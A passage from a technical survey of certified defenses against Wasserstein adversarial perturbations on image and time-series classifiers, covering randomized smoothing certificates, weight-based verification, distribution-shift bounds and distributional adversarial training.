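These are different models, however. The smoothed classifier uses a base classifier trained on noisy images and takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of each image, so it may well withstand attacks that fool an ordinary network. The certificates cover a meaningful fraction of the distance at which undefended networks fail, but these figures don't provide an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's robustness.

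Only a direct attack on a Wasserstein-smoothed image classifier could measure this gap, and no one seems to have published such a test using the stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Hu and colleagues cite Wasserstein smoothing as a certified defense but did not attack it.

The closest experiment is in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, which adapts the defense to electrocardiogram classifiers. Under the paper's Wasserstein attack, smoothing recovered some accuracy but had limitations in many cases. This is weak evidence about images because the recordings are one-dimensional, with 96 to 160 values each in the three main datasets, and those datasets have only 23 to 500 training examples. The attack is also imperfect because its projection uses gradient descent, which may not find the nearest point in the Wasserstein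 ball.

### Separating the causes

Part of the gap comes from the certificate's formula and can be removed without new experiments. For the same votes, the tighter bound from the section on the certificate raises the median certified radius on MNIST from 0.0132 to about 0.023. At the original median radius, the tighter bound guarantees the winning class at least 93% of the votes, compared with 7% under Levine and Feizi's condition.

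The number of samples matters much less at this noise level. If the 99.6% vote share behind the median radius were the exact probability, the original formula would give a radius of 0.0138 instead of 0.0132. Certifying the same classifier with 100,000 copies would test this. The extra copies should help far more at σ = 0.005, where the number of samples limits the median radius.

To measure how weak the attack is, a researcher could keep the smoothed classifier fixed and replace projected Sinkhorn with exact projection. The attack would start below the certified radius, and the researcher would record the exact distance of each altered image from the original. Any drop in the median distance would come from the better attack.

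The gradient estimate should be tested separately. Averaging over 128 noisy copies leaves a random error of about 9% of the spread between copies. The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it moves a pixel whose true gradient is half the size of this error in the wrong direction about 31% of the time. Using 512 copies would halve the error. If accuracy then fell, the original attack was too noisy. A step proportional to the gradient, like the one Hu and colleagues use, would also reduce the influence of pixels with small gradients.

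Two of the corrections can be roughly estimated. The formula accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the unused attack budget for perhaps 4.5, which together would shrink the gap from 100 to about 13. The rest must come from closer adversarial images that the attack missed, or from the generality of the certificate.

The certificate has to hold for every base classifier that produces the same votes, including functions that no trained network resembles. A researcher could check how close a real network comes to this worst case by counting votes on attacked images at known distances. At the median certified radius, the guaranteed minimum vote share is 93%. If the best available attack lowers the share only from 99.5% to 99%, the network is probably much more stable than the worst case. But a weak attack would produce the same result, so the test is informative only with a strong attack.

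Wegel and colleagues provide some evidence that a proof can certify larger radii when it uses the network's weights. They certified a three-layer MNIST network without smoothing, using a program that bounds the output of each layer. The network's accuracy was around 98%, similar to that of Levine and Feizi's base classifier, and its certified radii were about four times as large as Levine and Feizi's. However, Wegel and colleagues use the L1 ground distance, while Levine and Feizi report radii for L2, so if the comparison did not convert between them, the true factor is about 2.8.

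This result doesn't show that the smoothed classifier has a larger safe radius, because the two certificates are for different classifiers. Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, since their method scales poorly with network depth, while a smoothing certificate doesn't depend on depth.

The certificate also covers flow plans that produce negative pixels, which no attacker could submit. Wegel and colleagues excluded such plans in one example with a linear classifier, and the certified radius grew by a factor of about 1.6. The entire increase comes from this restriction, because the exact radius can be computed for a linear classifier. Nobody has measured the effect for a smoothed neural network.

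### Adversarial training of the base classifier

Levine and Feizi suggest adversarial training to make the smoothed classifier more robust. Salman and colleagues train by attacking the smoothed classifier and fitting the base classifier to noisy copies of the attacked images. This could improve accuracy under attack, and could also enlarge the certificates if the base classifier became more consistent under noise.

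The main obstacle is computation. If each attack takes 50 steps and averages the gradient over eight noisy copies, training requires 400 gradient computations per image, plus 50 projections onto the Wasserstein ball. Levine and Feizi warned that this might require significant resources. The Frank-Wolfe attack, which Wu and colleagues already use for adversarial training because it is fast, would now reduce the computation.

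There seems to be no published attempt to combine adversarial training with Wasserstein smoothing, but combining adversarial training with smoothing has worked in a related setting. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) applies smoothing to detectors of hidden marks in AI-generated images. Adversarial training greatly reduced the certified rate of missed watermarks and slightly reduced the certified rate of false alarms. The comparison kept the visual quality of the watermarked images nearly equal, so the gain did not come from more visible marks.

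For Wasserstein smoothing, the number of samples would limit the gain in certified radius. At σ = 0.01, the largest radius the original formula could certify with the same number of samples is 0.0203, about 1.5 times the current median certified radius. Doubling the noise would double this limit, but at σ = 0.02 the current base classifier labels only 80% of noisy digits correctly. Adversarial training at that noise level would have to raise the lower bound on the winning class's probability for the median digit from about 87% to about 93% just to match the current median radius.

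## Other guarantees stated in Wasserstein distance

Researchers use "Wasserstein robustness" in two senses. Wasserstein smoothing guarantees that the predicted class of a single image stays the same when pixel mass moves within that image by a limited amount. Other work limits how far a whole collection of images moves, usually on average, and certifies accuracy over the collection.

### Certifying a network through its weights

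The 2021 framework of Wegel and colleagues guarantees the class of a single image without noise or votes. It converts an image classifier into a classifier of flow plans, then runs an existing verifier for L1 changes on the new classifier.

The conversion changes only the first layer. Fix a reference image R. A flow plan δ produces the image R + Aδ, where A is the matrix that turns flows into pixel changes. If the first layer computes Wx + b on an image x, then on a flow plan it computes

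W(R + Aδ) + b = (WA)δ + (WR + b).

This is an ordinary first layer with weights WA and bias WR + b, so any verifier that could handle the old network can handle the new one. The method only requires the network's first operation to be linear, as it is in fully connected and convolutional networks.

The weight on each flow is the difference between the weights on the two pixels it connects. If a unit has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 on three pixels in a row, its weights on the two flows are 0.3 and −0.6. A flow budget of 0.1 can therefore change the unit's input by at most 0.06.

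Pixel intervals gave a lower bound of 0 for the sum of ten white pixels at radius 0.01. In the flow domain, the largest weight is 1, so the sum can fall by only about one white pixel, and the lower bound is about 9.

The verifier also needs a starting flow plan. As in Wasserstein smoothing, this can be any flow plan δx that produces the image x from R, and an L1 radius around it is also a Wasserstein radius for the image. Wegel and colleagues find such a plan by computing a transport plan from R to x, which doesn't have to be optimal, and routing each transfer of mass through neighboring pixels.

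A refined version of the method checks only flow plans that produce valid images (Aδ + R ≥ 0). With a complete verifier, one that always finds a class change if there is one, the resulting radius is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial image. Without the restriction to valid images, even a complete verifier can stop too early, at a plan that produces negative pixels.

For a linear classifier, the unrestricted radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the correct class's lead divided by the largest flow weight in the difference between the two classes' scores. The corresponding attack moves all its mass between one pair of pixels. At a radius of 0.04, it must move 4% of the image's mass between them, but a white pixel in a typical digit holds only about 1%. Excluding such plans produced the 1.6-fold gain that Wegel and colleagues found in their linear example. In the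 same example, an L2 certificate in the flow domain was about one-tenth the size of the L1 certificate.

### The choice of reference image

Wegel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reference image affects the certified radius. They certified 100 MNIST digits with FROWN, a verifier that may fail to prove a true guarantee, using six references: two random images, two with all their mass on one pixel, and two MNIST digits. The average radius hardly changed between references, but the radii for individual digits differed significantly. They therefore suggest trying several references and keeping the largest radius.

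These differences are hard to explain, because the reference cancels out here as it does in Wasserstein smoothing, so the verifier's problem should be the same for every reference. Numerical error or randomness in the verifier's search could cause them. So could a transport solver that reproduces the image only approximately, in which case the largest radius might apply to a slightly different image. A simple check is to use the image itself as the reference, which makes δx zero and removes the need for a transport solver.

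In comparing their result with Levine and Feizi's, Wegel and colleagues report only that their radius is around four times as large. If they compared against Levine and Feizi's best MNIST median, 0.0132, their radius would be about 0.05, enough to move the brightness of five white pixels by one pixel.

### An attack in the flow domain

The same conversion gives an attack that starts from δx, takes gradient steps to reduce the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and projects the plan back into the permitted region after any step that leaves it. The gradient for each flow is the difference between the image gradients at its two pixels, so the attack moves brightness from pixels where it helps the correct class toward pixels where it helps the rival.

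The permitted region contains all plans within L1 distance ε of δx that produce valid images, so every result lies in the Wasserstein ball. However, the attack need not find the shortest plan that produces its image, so the image's Wasserstein distance from the original may be less than ε. Wegel and colleagues call for a thorough evaluation of the attack.

### Wasserstein smoothing for electrocardiograms

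In the electrocardiogram study, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, mass moves between moments in time, so a signal behaves like a single row of pixels, with one flow between each reading and the next.

Noise on these flows behaves differently from noise in two dimensions. Each reading away from the ends is involved in two flows, so its noise has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. The noise in the total over any interior stretch has the same standard deviation, whatever the stretch's length, because mass can enter or leave only at its two ends. The noise therefore hardly affects slow changes in the signal, but it can obscure a narrow spike.

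On a line, the L1 and L2 ground distances are equal, so the certified radius is

ρ = (σ / 2√2) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The study estimates p by averaging the network's output over 100 noisy copies. At σ = 0.01, certified accuracy is 100% for radii below 0.01, then falls until the radius reaches about 0.1. The 100% probably refers only to signals that the network already classified correctly, since the networks' accuracies on the three main datasets range from 83% to 99.3%.

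The larger radii are not reliable, because the study gives no confidence bound for p. Even if all 100 copies got the same label, a 95% bound would be only 0.970, which gives a radius of 0.0124. A radius of 0.1 requires p to be within a trillionth of 1, and 100 samples can't establish that. The flat part of the curve probably consists of signals whose estimated p was so close to 1 that the formula gave them an almost unlimited radius.

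Another experiment, with σ = 0.1, tested smoothing only on signals that an attack had already caused an undefended network to misclassify. Smoothing recovered some accuracy against small attacks, but above a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 the gain was limited and stayed constant. Two attacked signals at about that distance looked almost the same as the originals. When the attack could change each reading by up to 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance on both datasets tested.

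At this noise level, a radius of 0.06 requires p to be only about 0.85, so the small gain suggests that the networks often failed on noisy copies of these signals. Levine and Feizi trained their base classifiers on noisy inputs. The study doesn't mention doing this, so such training might improve the result.

### Certificates for single inputs since 2021

Four brief searches of arXiv and the web found no new certificate for single images within a Wasserstein ball from 2022 to 2026, though they could have missed one. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still defines certifiable robustness by changes within a norm ball.

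The closest result is for graphs, such as networks of linked atoms or people. *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) certifies graph classifiers against changes to a graph's links. Jin and colleagues measure these changes with a Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points inside one object with those inside another, so the two objects don't need a shared set of positions. This suits graphs because renumbering the nodes leaves the graph the same. They found their certificate and a matching attack effective on graph convolutional networks. Their distance doesn't measure how brightness moves across a pixel grid, so the certificate gives no radius for the attacks on images.

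### A budget for each image or for the whole dataset

The other kind of Wasserstein robustness concerns changes to a whole dataset. Each image is a point with a share of the total mass, and the ground distance between two images is the size of the change from one to the other, often measured in an Lp norm. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is then the smallest average change that turns one into the other.

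Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, and fooling it takes a change of 0.25 on each of the first four and 0.6 on each of the other six. An attacker who may change each image by at most 0.1 can't fool it on any of them. An attacker who may change the images by 0.1 on average can make changes that total 1.0, which is enough to change the first four by 0.25 each. Accuracy then falls to 60%, even though the limit is 0.1 in both cases.

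The average budget allows at least as much as a per-image budget of the same size, since an attacker can divide it evenly among the images. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) puts both in one framework by assigning a transport cost to every change. A cost that is zero up to some size of change and infinite beyond it gives the usual fixed limit for each input.

### A certificate for accuracy under shift

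Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, prove a lower bound on accuracy for every shift within an average budget. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and runs the network once, without a vote. If the average change is at most ε, accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε). For changes measured in the L2 norm and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

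ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1.

In the proof, if an attack moves one image by a distance d, the distributions of its noisy copies before and after still overlap, so the chance of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(d). Averaging over all images bounds the change in accuracy by the average of ψ(d). Because ψ rises more and more slowly as d grows, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, so the bound holds however the attacker divides the budget among the images.

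At σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.25, ψ is about 0.197, so a classifier that is right on 70% of noisy inputs before the shift is right on at least 50.3% after it. Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy over a whole distribution with 100,000 samples, as many as Cohen and colleagues use for one image. Certification takes about 25 seconds per model at 99.9% confidence.

They apply the bound to natural changes as well as attacks. A color shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors, and its size is measured by the logarithms of those factors. Two color shifts in a row are equivalent to a single shift whose logarithms are the sums of theirs, so noise can be added to the logarithms, much as Wasserstein smoothing adds it to flows.

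Noise can completely remove the effect of some shifts. Rotating all the hues in an image by a uniformly random angle gives the same distribution of noisy copies whether or not the hues were already shifted. The shift therefore can't lower accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues certify 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. For color shifts of any size, they certify 87.1% by keeping one randomly chosen color channel and rescaling it to full brightness.

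To test the certificate against attacks, they first found the smallest L2 change that fooled an undefended network on each image, then attacked only the images where this change was below a threshold. At the same average budget, the smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under attack. For natural changes, they used random shifts in the comparison. In an earlier version of the work, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that worst-case shifts could lower the undefended accuracy further.

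The bound also limits attempts to make data "unlearnable". Someone who wants to prevent training on their photographs can alter them so that a network trained on them does well on other altered photographs but badly on clean ones. If the alterations are small on average, the smoothed network's accuracies on altered and clean photographs differ by at most ψ(ε).

Kumar and colleagues don't apply their theorem to flows, but flow plans add up in the way it requires. With Laplace noise of scale b, the Laplace inequality implies that a perturbation of size ε changes any probability by at most (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k = exp(ε/b). Levine and Feizi's MNIST base classifier labels 94.95% of single noisy digits correctly at σ = 0.01. If an attacker moves pixel mass by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.002, measured with L1 ground distance, this accuracy stays above about 80%. The calculation ignores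 sampling error in the starting accuracy.

### Distributional attacks and training

Most other work on shifted datasets measures accuracy under attack without proving a lower bound. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* searches for a nearby misclassified version of each image, then uses a linear program to allocate the shared budget across the images. The table gives the resulting accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network. All budgets are 8/255, and the change to each image is measured in the L-infinity norm.

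| Limit on the changes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 84.6% |
| Largest change to any image | 58.5% |
| Root-mean-square change | 25.2% |
| Average change | 12.9% |

These are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy, because a better search could find closer misclassified images. Partial Sinkhorn, a 2026 attack by Bertolace and colleagues, uses an entropy term to search within an average budget.

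Training against Wasserstein distributional attacks makes networks more resistant to them. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 epochs. Their attack limits the root-mean-square change across images to a fixed budget and changes images with larger gradients more. If two images have gradients of size 3 and 1, their first steps are 1.34 and 0.45 times the budget.

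Accuracy under this attack rose on all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. Accuracy under a fixed limit for each image also rose, by two to three points, on the two networks trained only on the original data, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on the three trained with extra data. Bai and colleagues measured these accuracies with 20-step attacks, so a stronger attack might reduce the gains.

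*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) trains models against shifted datasets, with an entropy term in the transport problem. On MNIST, the method was more accurate than the baseline at every attack size tested, though the results depended strongly on the entropy weight. The attack limited the L2 norm of the perturbation, so these results also provide no evidence about attacks that move pixel mass.

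Finance researchers have adopted similar methods for deep hedging, in which a neural network learns trades that offset a financial contract's risk. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) gives each simulated price path its own budget under a common limit. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) adds a budget for making some paths more likely than others. It proves that its attack approaches the worst case as both budgets shrink to zero, but this does not bound the loss at a particular budget.

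### Why a dataset guarantee can't certify one image

An average budget puts almost no limit on the change to any one image. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an average L2 budget of 0.01 allows a total change of 100. The largest possible change to one image is about 55. An attacker could replace any chosen image with any other and have nearly half the budget left. The chosen image would have no protection, even though accuracy over the test set would barely change.

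The first step of Kumar and colleagues' proof applies to a single image, but it requires the probability of a correct answer for that image, which can't be determined from the accuracy over a dataset. A defender would have to estimate it by classifying many noisy copies of the image, as in ordinary randomized smoothing. With a lower bound of 0.897 on this probability and σ = 0.5, the step would give an L2 radius of 0.52, compared with 0.63 from Cohen and colleagues' formula. Neither radius limits how far brightness moves, so a Wasserstein radius for the image would need a further conversion.

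Guarantees for single images imply one for the dataset. Levine and Feizi's best MNIST classifier certifies the correct class for at least half the test digits at radius 0.0132. An attacker limited to an average change of 0.00132 per image can change at most a tenth of the digits by 0.0132 or more, so at least 40% of the test set stays correctly classified.
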